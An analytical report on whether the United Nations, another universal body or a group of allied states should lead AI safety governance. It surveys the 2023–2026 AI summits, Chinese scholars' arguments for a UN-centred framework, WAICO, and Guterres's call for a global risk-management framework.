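# Who should lead AI safety governance: the United Nations, another universal body, or a group of allies

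## The choice between universal and allied leadership

AI safety governance is the rules, tests and oversight that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from people who misuse a system and from systems that people can no longer control. Each government can make rules for its own territory, but a system built in one country can do damage in many others. Since 2023, governments have also looked for an international body to set and oversee common rules, but they have not agreed on which one. Some want the United Nations, while others would rather begin with a small group of friendly states.

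The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the standard description, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Because this definition shifts as models improve, whoever governs frontier AI has to keep revising what falls under the rules. Very few countries work at the frontier, so nearly all other governments are asking for a say over systems they do not build. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN expert panel's figures showing that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest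 AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%.

A universal institution, such as the United Nations, is open to every state on equal terms. A minilateral arrangement is an agreement among a small, chosen group of states. The allied-first approach begins with a minilateral agreement among like-minded states, then invites others to join it. In practice, the distinction between universal and chosen membership is not always clear. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that new AI forums commonly begin with a few like-minded countries and add partners over time, with some reaching fifty or more. The remaining difference between such a forum and a universal one is which states helped draft the text.

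### Four meanings of "lead"

People who disagree about who should lead often have different jobs in mind. Natorski describes a 2023 survey in which Maas and Villalobos sorted 47 proposals for international AI institutions by function. The functions that matter most here are convening talks, assessing evidence, writing standards, and checking or enforcing compliance with them.

Whoever convenes the talks sets the date, chooses the participants and usually writes the first draft of the text they will sign. The importance of drafting is easy to underestimate. Around 80 countries sent delegations to a series of summits on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. A diplomat told Natorski that the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before the first summit opened.

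Assessing evidence means establishing what AI systems can do and how serious the risks are, in a form that governments will accept as common ground. It gives nobody the power to tell a state what to do. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI even kept policy recommendations out of its first report because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

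Standards set out what a developer or a state ought to do, such as which tests a model should pass before release. A country that the drafters consider indispensable has a good deal of influence over what the standards say. When the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, drew up its AI principles, the South Korean chairman steered the debate towards a text that the United States could accept, according to an official whom Natorski interviewed.

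The remaining job is to check whether states and companies have kept their promises, which specialists call verification, and to penalise those that have not. So far, only national and regional authorities do this, and they do little of it. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI or study its risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all centred their work on safety tests and that none had regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office has such powers within the EU, but no international body has them over frontier AI.

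A government could consistently want the United Nations to assess the evidence and a group of allies to write the standards. Membership matters more for some jobs than for others. A state can ignore a scientific report it dislikes, but if it accepts inspection, it has to open its laboratories, or those of its companies, and will care a great deal about who sends the inspectors.

### Four summits, 2023–2026

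The choice took its present form at four summits. The host government ran each one and decided whom to invite, so none was a universal institution.

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government at first described it as a meeting for "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, and then invited China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own party, wrote to him asking him to withdraw the invitation. Her letter, quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, said that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) records that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

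The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, answered that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding China, in remarks carried by The Independent. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that he did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without engaging China. A commentator for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government added, in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, that shutting China out would do nothing to slow its AI development. These arguments largely did not address Truss's doubt that China would keep a promise. She could be right about that, and the ministers could also be right to doubt that a promise without China would be worth much.

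All 28 countries represented at Bletchley, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said of those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought it would never agree, "Both were wrong." He had a point about the second group, but the declaration did not test Truss's prediction. Its signatories resolved to study the risks together and to build national policies that might differ from country to country, and those commitments are too loose for anyone to show that China or Britain had broken them.

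Britain tried both approaches within two days. A wide group of governments described the danger, and on the second day a smaller group reached a more demanding agreement on testing the models. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed joint work with ten AI firms on testing new models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after release. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sunak called them "like-minded governments". China is not among them. According to The Japan Times (2023), however, its science ministry announced the next day that Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, which Britain had not made public. A University of Southampton article, *Rival powers agree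 that AI poses new risks* (2023), also places him in the closed-door sessions.

In Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), Zhang Linghan, one of two Chinese members of a UN advisory body on AI, called the declaration an important step but said that mechanisms under the United Nations were the most likely to build consensus in the long run.

South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and again convened both a smaller group and a wider one. The leaders' session brought back the same ten countries and the European Union. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirmed that they would coordinate on the science of AI safety. They annexed the statement to a declaration in which they promised to nurture networks between their safety institutes and called for the protection of democratic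 values. That call is more typical of a group of democracies than of a general forum.

A larger group of ministers met the next day. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes their main result, an agreement to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union. Compared with the Bletchley list, it adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. China's absence was not necessarily a refusal, since Ireland is also missing even though it belongs to the European Union, which endorsed the text.

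France hosted the summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 and changed both its name and its subject from AI safety to AI "action". Participants came from more than 100 countries. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and competition. One of its six paragraphs covers trust and safety, and it mostly commends the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. China and India signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Press counts of the signatories vary because the lists mix states with other bodies. One published copy lists 57 states (Estonia appears twice), followed by international organizations, research institutes, campaign groups and a company.

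The two governments' reasons for refusing are less clear than later accounts suggest. Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". Reuters reported at the time that the United States gave no immediate reason and that a British spokesperson said only that the country would sign what was in its national interest. In another statement, which appears in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, Britain complained that the text offered too little that was practical on global governance. That is close to the opposite of objecting to global governance itself. Both countries had changed governments since Seoul. The allies were also divided, since Australia, Singapore and the European Union signed alongside China.

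India hosted the February 2026 AI summit, the first in the Global South. The official text of the New Delhi Declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 90 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Lower figures in the press date from earlier in the count. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organizations, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The signatories described the frameworks they welcomed as voluntary, and the declaration does not contain the word "safety".

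Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories tripled and the safety content almost disappeared. The summits cannot show that the growth caused this loss, because each host also chose a new subject, and nobody asked the ninety countries in New Delhi to accept the testing plans of the eleven participants at Bletchley. The United States was willing to sign a broad text alongside China in 2023 and again in 2026, so its objection in Paris was probably not to the number of participants.

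### The bodies in question and the four positions

Outside the summits, the argument centers on seven bodies and processes, some universal and some not. Tanner and colleagues describe the UN bodies and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, as they stood in August 2026. Natorski lists the members of the Hiroshima process, begun by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and gives the drafting history of the Council of Europe's convention. The Council is a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The list of safety institutes comes from Araujo and colleagues, who compiled it in 2024.

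| Body | Membership | Legal form | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Expert body with a three-year mandate from the UN General Assembly | Report each year on the evidence about AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part | Forum under a General Assembly resolution, with sessions in 2026 and 2027 | Discuss AI governance |
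| Network of AI safety institutes | Government bodies; in 2024 the UK, US, EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had one | Voluntary cooperation | Share research and methods for testing advanced AI |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, with a Friends Group of 54 states and the EU | Non-binding principles and code of conduct | Guide the developers of advanced AI |
| Council of Europe convention | Drafted by 46 member states, the EU, observers including the US, and six other states; open to all | Treaty, binding on those that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use |
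| WAICO | 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 | Intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai | Promote cooperation on AI |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Talks between two governments | Discuss AI risks |

The debate over who should lead AI safety governance includes four positions. China's government and many Chinese experts want the United Nations to be the "main channel" of AI governance, so that every state has an equal say in writing the rules. Supporters of the allied-first approach want the United States and like-minded countries to agree on demanding rules among themselves and then open them to others. Supporters of starting with a US–China agreement argue that the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so they have to agree before anyone else's rules can be effective. The US government rejects global control of AI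 and wants Americans to keep control of decisions about American systems.

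## What Chinese experts prefer, and why

Chinese scholars who take part in the public debate on AI governance tend to want the United Nations at its center. Three of them explained why in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Tang Shiqi is dean of the School of International Studies at Peking University, and Song Guoyou is a professor at Fudan University's Institute of International Studies. Their conversation, *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (roughly "Improving the Global Governance of AI"), first appeared on 27 April 2026. They spoke before Xi Jinping's speech on AI and the signing of WAICO's founding agreement, both in July, though a later reprint could look like a response to those events.

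### The argument in People's Daily

In *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, which the newsletter Tracking People's Daily published in English, Xue says that a few technologically powerful countries cannot decide the rules for everyone. He thinks all countries, whatever their size or ability, should take part equally in making the rules, and that developing countries should have more representation than they do now. Tang wants seats allocated fairly wherever states negotiate over AI, so that the demands of the Global South can influence the direction of the technology.

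Xue believes that only an inclusive process can produce a real consensus. He also argues that a flaw in one country's technology may set off chain reactions around the world, so he wants countries to develop safety technology together, agree on unified standards and set up joint emergency procedures. That risk is a good argument for rules that apply everywhere, but it does not show that every country should have an equal hand in writing them. A few capable states could in principle write good rules that all the others adopt. Xue's point about consensus rules this out only if countries are reluctant to accept rules that others wrote.

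The scholars also object to blocs. Xue blames certain countries for "decoupling" and for building a "small yard" with "high fences", a phrase from American policy debates for tight controls on a narrow set of strategic technologies. He says these controls have damaged once closely connected research and industrial networks. Song calls for "open intelligence", meaning that a few major powers should not form camps around AI and blockade everyone else. Neither names the United States in these passages.

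Xue's complaint about a "maze of rules" is more practical. The United Nations, the OECD and others are promoting guidelines, while individual countries keep their own standards. Nobody coordinates these rules, which overlap and sometimes conflict, so governments put a lot of resources into carrying them out and get little in return. This is a reason to want a single coordinator, but it doesn't by itself show that the coordinator should be the United Nations, which Xue includes among the bodies whose rules make up the maze.

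The newsletter concludes that all three scholars see very little room for a grand bargain among the great powers. This is a fair reading, though none of them puts it that way. Xue says that the leading countries in AI are competing, not cooperating, and contrasts this with climate change, on which countries reached a consensus in friendlier times. Tang does not expect the rivalry to change fundamentally in the short term, so he would seek a balance between national security, economic competition and openness.

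This pessimism is also a problem for the scholars' own proposal. If the United States and China will not bargain with each other directly, they seem unlikely to accept real limits in a body with 191 other members. The scholars would start with specific projects. Song suggests joint control of military AI, and cooperation on health care and disaster relief. Tang suggests that the major powers build shared systems for monitoring carbon emissions, warning of epidemics and managing crops, then open them to developing countries. Apart from the control of military AI, these are development projects, which might build some trust but would leave frontier AI without new rules.

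Some of the problems the scholars raise would affect any institution. Tang points out that governments can track trade or climate change through things they can observe and control, but AI governance deals with computing power, algorithms, data and models, so it lacks a clear "anchor point". (Computing power is arguably an exception, since it depends on chips and data centers that inspectors could count.) Both Tang and Song worry about private companies. Tang notes that officials increasingly rely for information on AI systems that companies control. Song expects companies to resist a government-led scheme because they want market leadership and high profits.

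Song also says that some countries with less developed AI have little enthusiasm for building global governance, because they have not yet felt the technology's effects. This complicates any argument for the United Nations that relies on developing countries' demand for a seat.

When the newspaper asked how countries could break the deadlock, Xue replied that they must firmly support the United Nations as the main channel, including its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue. Song also supported the Dialogue and wanted more rule-making within the UN framework. The newsletter's author writes that all three scholars back a UN-centered framework, but the published conversation has no answer from Tang to this question, and his translated answers never mention the United Nations. He called for a fair allocation of seats, which is compatible with a UN process but does not commit him to one.

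### A UN platform with powers of its own

The conversation leaves open what the United Nations would do. The World Internet Conference, a China-based forum on internet policy, sets out a much more detailed plan in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include academics in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but everyone in the writing group came from a Chinese institution or from the conference.

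Zeng's group argues that a handful of countries hold most of the decision-making power. As evidence, it cites the Global Index for AI Safety 2025, in which only 6 of 40 countries had signed all five of the international AI safety declarations and initiatives counted. The group does not name the six countries or the five texts.

The count is weaker evidence of exclusion than it looks. A country could miss the full set because nobody invited it, because it declined, or because it signed only four of the five texts. If the five include the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, the United States and the United Kingdom are not among the six, though both are clearly influential. The group also cites a more relevant UN count. Of the 193 member states, 7 had taken part in all seven of the major governance initiatives and 118 in none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. Even this count does not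 distinguish countries that were not invited from those that were not interested, and Song's remark suggests that there are some of both.

For the longer term, Zeng's group proposes a global platform for AI safety with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, drawing on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The platform would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have some authority to oversee how states carry them out. States would take on obligations gradually, through instruments such as international conventions. The group's models include the scientific assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the emergency procedures of the International Health Regulations. For the gravest dangers, the group wants a way to suspend hazardous research, restrict funding and stop dangerous deployments across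 several countries at short notice.

A platform like this would do every job from convening talks to checking compliance. It would also be hard to reconcile with national sovereignty, which the group promises to respect. To stop research inside a country, the platform would have to either overrule the government there or wait for its consent. The group writes of "coordinated measures", which suggests consent, and in that case emergency action would have to wait until the slowest government agreed.

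Zeng's group acknowledges that multilateral negotiations usually take years, while AI systems change within months or even weeks. It also finds that the UN's work on AI is scattered among bodies that do not coordinate well enough. UNESCO handles ethics, the International Telecommunication Union handles technical standards, the Human Rights Council handles privacy, and the Secretary-General's technology envoy leads the process for the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital cooperation.

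Some parts of the plan depend on smaller groups. Experts would handle routine risks, and only the most sensitive ones would go to senior government leaders. The group also wants major economies to be the first to recognize one another's test results for high-risk uses of AI. This is a fairly large concession to people who think serious safety work has to start with a few capable states.

### The official line since 2023

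The Chinese government's position has become more definite over time. It set out an early version in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). The government supported discussions within the UN framework about establishing an international institution to govern AI, but supporting discussions committed it to very little. It also called for a testing system with risk-based levels, and wanted every country to be able to take part in AI governance and share in the benefits.

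In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means help with computing power, skills and institutions for countries that lack them. *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, puts the number of co-sponsoring countries at more than 140. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treats the resolution as an example of growing Chinese influence because it connects AI with national sovereignty as well as with development.

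Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The thirteen-point plan endorses a leading role for the United Nations as the "main channel", and Li proposed a new Chinese-initiated organization, WAICO, on the same occasion.

Xi himself addressed AI governance at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, summarized the speech for Global Times reporters Lin and Chen in *From digital to embodied intelligence*. Xi called for pursuing openness and innovation, keeping AI secure and controllable, encouraging exchange between civilizations, and improving global governance through solidarity. He also asked how the world could achieve "AI for all" while the divide between countries keeps widening. The official documents also combine safety with development, which is part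 of their appeal to countries whose main worry is getting access to AI at all.

By October, Xue (2026) was writing in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The Present State and Opportunities of Global AI Governance") that the world had moved that year from forming a consensus to building institutions. This seems generous, because in April he had told People's Daily that countries still disagreed about how to understand AI's risks and which red lines to draw. An institution for AI safety would need to settle those questions early.

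### The interests behind the preference

One reason China's government prefers the United Nations is sovereignty. Basu describes how American diplomats promoted an internet where information would flow freely and companies, engineers and campaigners would help states govern. China has been wary of that arrangement since the 1990s. Governments hold the votes in the General Assembly, so a government that wants states to make the decisions about AI will feel more comfortable there.

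Export controls are another reason Chinese experts prefer the United Nations. Zeng's group says that technology controls have failed to stop the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. It wants international rules for critical resources such as computing power and a multilateral mechanism for sharing technology. Countries that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China are unlikely to negotiate over those restrictions in a body of their own. At the United Nations, China can raise the issue alongside many other countries that struggle to obtain computing equipment. Zeng's group says that, relative to income per head, graphics processors often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones.

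China has also not been part of several of the smaller bodies. It was not in the smaller group that agreed on safety testing at Bletchley. When several governments agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes, Wasil and Durgin observed that China had not joined and had not announced an institute. China already has a seat in the General Assembly and does not need an invitation.

China can also expect support there. It co-chairs, with Zambia, a group of countries that promotes capacity-building, and more than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organizations came to one of the group's meetings in New York, according to Global Times. Xue is open about what China gains from helping poorer countries adopt AI. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, he said that Chinese companies would find business deploying AI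 systems and building infrastructure abroad, and that they could bring home new applications developed in other countries.

This suggests that Chinese support for the United Nations might last only while the UN respects sovereignty and leaves domestic matters to governments, though it does not refute the argument for equal participation. A UN inspectorate with access to Chinese laboratories would intrude on domestic matters, and none of the three scholars in People's Daily proposed one.

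### Where Chinese experts differ

The experts disagree mostly about how much to use other channels. Xue told People's Daily in April that countries should also take part in bilateral and other multilateral dialogues. Three days after the conversation appeared, he spoke on Capitol Hill at a meeting Senator Bernie Sanders had convened on the existential risks of AI. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports that Chinese and American scholars used the meeting to issue a joint warning and call for stronger cooperation. But in the July interview, Xue said there was little reason to expect more from the United States on global AI governance for the time being.

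Song is the most comfortable with small groups. He calls bilateral and small multilateral agreements a useful supplement to wider cooperation because they are more targeted and flexible and can gradually widen consensus. Supporters of the allied-first approach say much the same about how agreement spreads, but Song would keep the United Nations as the main forum.

Zeng's group is less welcoming, criticizing exclusive standards drawn up by "small cliques" and saying that bilateral agreements and regional blocs have weakened the coordination and openness of international rules. Taken literally, this criticism would also apply to a US–China agreement and to some of China's own diplomacy. Jiang (2025), in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors*, describes China as backing the UN as the main channel while also working with the Global South through BRICS, a group of large emerging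 economies. Song would use BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping that includes China and Russia, to form a common position for developing countries. Both groups have selective membership, so the complaint about cliques is probably aimed at groups that restrict technology or leave China out, not at selective membership itself.

"China's Vision for Global AI Governance" (*全球人工智能治理的中国愿景*; Wang and Zhang, 2025), by two researchers at Peking University, says that the Chinese approach prefers consultation to technological confrontation, and common security to one country's monopoly. It presents this as a practical way for countries that do not trust each other to cooperate. People who would start with a US–China agreement could accept nearly all of that, so it does not settle which channel should come first.

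Chinese experts who doubt the UN's capacity usually propose strengthening or supplementing it. Zeng's group describes slow negotiations and poor coordination, then recommends a stronger UN platform. Xue said in July that the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy and the power to convene, and that a state that refuses to carry out a UN measure would face moral condemnation. He added that many issues need concrete action, and gave this as the reason for WAICO, which he regards as a complement to the UN. A government that thinks it is in a race for a decisive technology may well be willing to accept condemnation if that is the main penalty for refusing a UN measure.

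### What the statements can show

All of this evidence comes from a fairly small number of prominent people. There does not appear to be a representative survey of Chinese experts on which institution should lead AI safety governance, so the share who put the United Nations first is unknown. A useful survey would have to include researchers beyond the heads of well-known institutes, protect their anonymity, and ask about each governance task separately.

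Collections of public statements have a more limited use. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment, then gave priority to officials, senior academics and others likely to advise the government. They included statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how many people disagreed. They say the search covered only public sources and was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their collection shows that some influential people in China take extreme AI risks seriously and that the government has expressed interest in an institution under the UN framework, but not how common either view is among experts.

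Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons, but state newspapers decide whom to interview and what to ask. People's Daily ran the April conversation in a series on studying and implementing Xi Jinping's political thought. In the Chinese text, Song opens his answer on international cooperation by quoting Xi, and Tang does the same in his answer on the Global South. The newsletter's English version omits both quotations. In July, the newspaper's interviewer asked Xue whether the Communist Party's record on new technologies reflected a consistent philosophy of governance, a question that hardly invited criticism of official policy.

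Xue's August article with Chen Ying, *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), appeared in a similar setting. Chen works at a research center for Xi Jinping Thought. The summary of the Chinese version, *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理* (People's Daily, 2026), includes a call to study and carry out the spirit of Xi's speech. A scholar who thought the United Nations was the wrong place to govern AI would have trouble publishing that opinion in such a venue.

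The scholars may mean what they say, even though their views match official policy. Researchers often help to shape that policy, so influence can run in either direction. Zhang Linghan called for UN mechanisms after the Bletchley summit, well before the Action Plan but after the government had published its own initiative, so her statement does not show who influenced whom.

The most informative remarks are probably the ones that official policy did not require. Song admitted that some developing countries are unenthusiastic about global governance, and Xue included the United Nations in his list of overlapping bodies. Tang said that AI powers should avoid exporting systems with particular values built in, through cloud services or ready-trained models, because they could create new forms of dependency. His principle would also apply to China. Basu points out that a Chinese company's language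 model might censor material about the right to protest wherever people used it.

Beyond the discussion in newspapers, Chinese scholars examine the UN's record in their own journals. The inaugural issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026) has articles by Xu Peixi on the UN's debates about lethal autonomous weapons and the Global Digital Compact, and by Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu on the role of international organizations.

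### Whether Beijing expects to control the United Nations

In an essay for Carnegie, Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, doubts that China's support for the United Nations has much to do with equality. He argues that Beijing wants global rules that match its system at home, where the state tightly controls information, and that it supports talks at the UN because it "increasingly believes it can control" that body. He expects China to use WAICO to line up friendly states before they negotiate at the UN. He also thinks the United States has made this easier by withdrawing from several international forums and cutting its diplomatic staff.

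China has built up the contacts and the record of sponsorship it needs to draft more of the UN's texts on AI. Governments also find it difficult to oppose a resolution that helps poor countries obtain AI, even when they dislike its language about sovereignty.

Basu has no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders believe and infers it from their support for UN processes. But that support also fits a simpler explanation. A country that has no place in several allied bodies, and faces technology controls from their members, would favor the United Nations even if it expected to lose some arguments there.

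The best reply to Basu uses his own evidence. He reports that China has not won wholesale support from developing countries, many of which also see value in liberal norms and human rights safeguards. He expects them to keep dealing with China, Europe and the United States according to their own needs, and to use the UN's Global Dialogue to propose their own rules. The 29 signatures on WAICO's founding agreement, which came two months after his essay, show more support for China's new institution than he had found, but they are still less than a sixth of the UN's membership. If most developing countries decide for themselves, China can influence the United Nations without controlling it.

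Basu also writes that the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. Powerful states usually prefer institutions that suit them, so if self-interest alone is a reason to reject China's choice, it is also a reason to reject the American one. The rest of his objection concerns the content of the rules, since a UN process could give every government an equal voice and still produce rules that protect governments better than the people they rule.

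Beijing's intentions would be clearer if it had to choose between supporting the United Nations and keeping its own freedom of action. It could, for example, back UN safety rules that limited what Chinese developers may build, and accept outside checks on compliance. Its 2023 initiative promised only to support discussions about an institution. Zeng's group went considerably further, with oversight, conventions and emergency measures, but its members were writing as experts. The government's Action Plan calls the United Nations the main channel, but publishing it did not commit the government to those measures.

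## The case for including every country

A government that entirely distrusts China's motives could still want every country to help govern AI, for four reasons. AI can harm people anywhere, so everyone exposed deserves a say. A ban does little good if developers can move to a country outside it. Governments follow rules more readily when they helped write them. And poorer countries will not accept limits unless they also share in the benefits. These arguments do not all support the same institution, and some are stronger arguments for giving every country a hearing than for giving it a vote.

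### Who is missing, and what Guterres proposes

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven AI initiatives, the count that Zeng Yi's group cites. The seven were the OECD AI principles, the G20 AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in Africa and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had taken part in at least one initiative.

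The Advisory Body also counted seven countries that took part in everything, but that figure is less informative. The seven are the members of the G7, and no other country could have matched them because one of the texts was a G7 statement. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so its figures measure absence from initiatives outside the United Nations, not from all AI diplomacy.

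Participation has grown since 2024. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and 90 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* ("Guterres Warns That AI Will Bring a Historic Shift of Power"). This can't be literally true, because it would mean that at most 82 of the UN's 193 members had taken part before, and 90 countries had signed in New Delhi five months earlier. He may have meant that the 111 had never joined initiatives like the seven that the Advisory Body counted.

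UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to move from wider discussion to common rules. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, he asked governments to agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI, shared ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and safeguards that match those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also asked them to work toward a multilateral framework for AI risk management with "credible and independent oversight". The day before, at a summit in Barbados, he had called on them to develop the framework within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

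Verifying a risk means confirming what a system can do, not checking whether a company or state has kept a promise. In Xinhua's account, Guterres did not say who would verify the risks. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways to assess and manage risks, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* ("Humanity Must Keep Control of Its Own World"). The framework is far more modest than the platform Zeng's group would build, which would have conventions and emergency powers. Even so, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* ("The Greatest Transfer of Power in Human History"). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade both governments.

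### Harm that crosses borders

The Advisory Body argues that it is hard for any one country to govern uses of AI that do damage across borders, because national rules end at the border. At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. According to Noroeste, she also complained that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them.

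Barbados could in principle write both demands into its own laws or purchasing contracts without a seat in any international body, but losing Barbados as a customer would probably do a company little harm. Small countries would do better by bargaining together, though they could also do that in a coalition of their own.

The countries most exposed are often the least able to respond. According to Gill's figures in Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. This gap is a good reason to share warnings and expertise with every government, but a weaker reason to give each one an equal vote. Similarly, countries downwind of a nuclear plant have a strong claim to information and compensation, but few people would give each of them an equal vote on the reactor's design.

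Consulting widely also has a practical benefit, because the people writing the rules may not know where the systems fail. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles, and may be less safe in them, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. A developer that tests a model only in English could miss those failures, and so could a government that relies on the developer's results.

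### Developers who move elsewhere

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by the RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), makes the usual argument that countries with looser rules can become havens for AI developers. Countries that compete for investment have a reason to weaken their safeguards, and a developer that faces strict rules in one country can move to another. A common minimum standard would remove much of the advantage of moving. The Advisory Body concludes that rules on AI must apply worldwide to be effective.

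Small risks add up when many countries are outside the rules. If each of the 118 countries in the UN count independently had a 1% chance of hosting a developer that other countries had banned, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹¹⁸, or about 69%.

Some countries are far more likely than others to become havens for frontier AI development, though. Computing power is so concentrated in the United States and China that a developer banned in both would struggle to train a frontier model almost anywhere else. Running or modifying a released model takes much less computing power, so havens are a more immediate problem for misuse than for the development of the most capable systems. This could change as more countries acquire computing power.

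Joining an agreement would not by itself stop a country from being a haven, because its government could fail to enforce the rules. Other countries can also put pressure on a haven without making it a member. In a message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If enough large markets required this, they could impose safety rules on developers in countries that had no part in writing them. The danger of havens is therefore a reason for rules to reach every country, but it doesn't settle who should draft them.

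### Rules written by a few

Some governments have already objected to rules that a smaller group drafted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* gives the example of international tax, where countries that considered the OECD's allocation of taxing rights unfair are now pursuing a tax convention at the United Nations. Many of them see a UN process on AI as a way to avoid depending on technology and rules they did not help develop. Russia objected even earlier in the process. At a Security Council briefing in December 2024, it warned against imposing West-led rules on AI, according to a United Nations press account.

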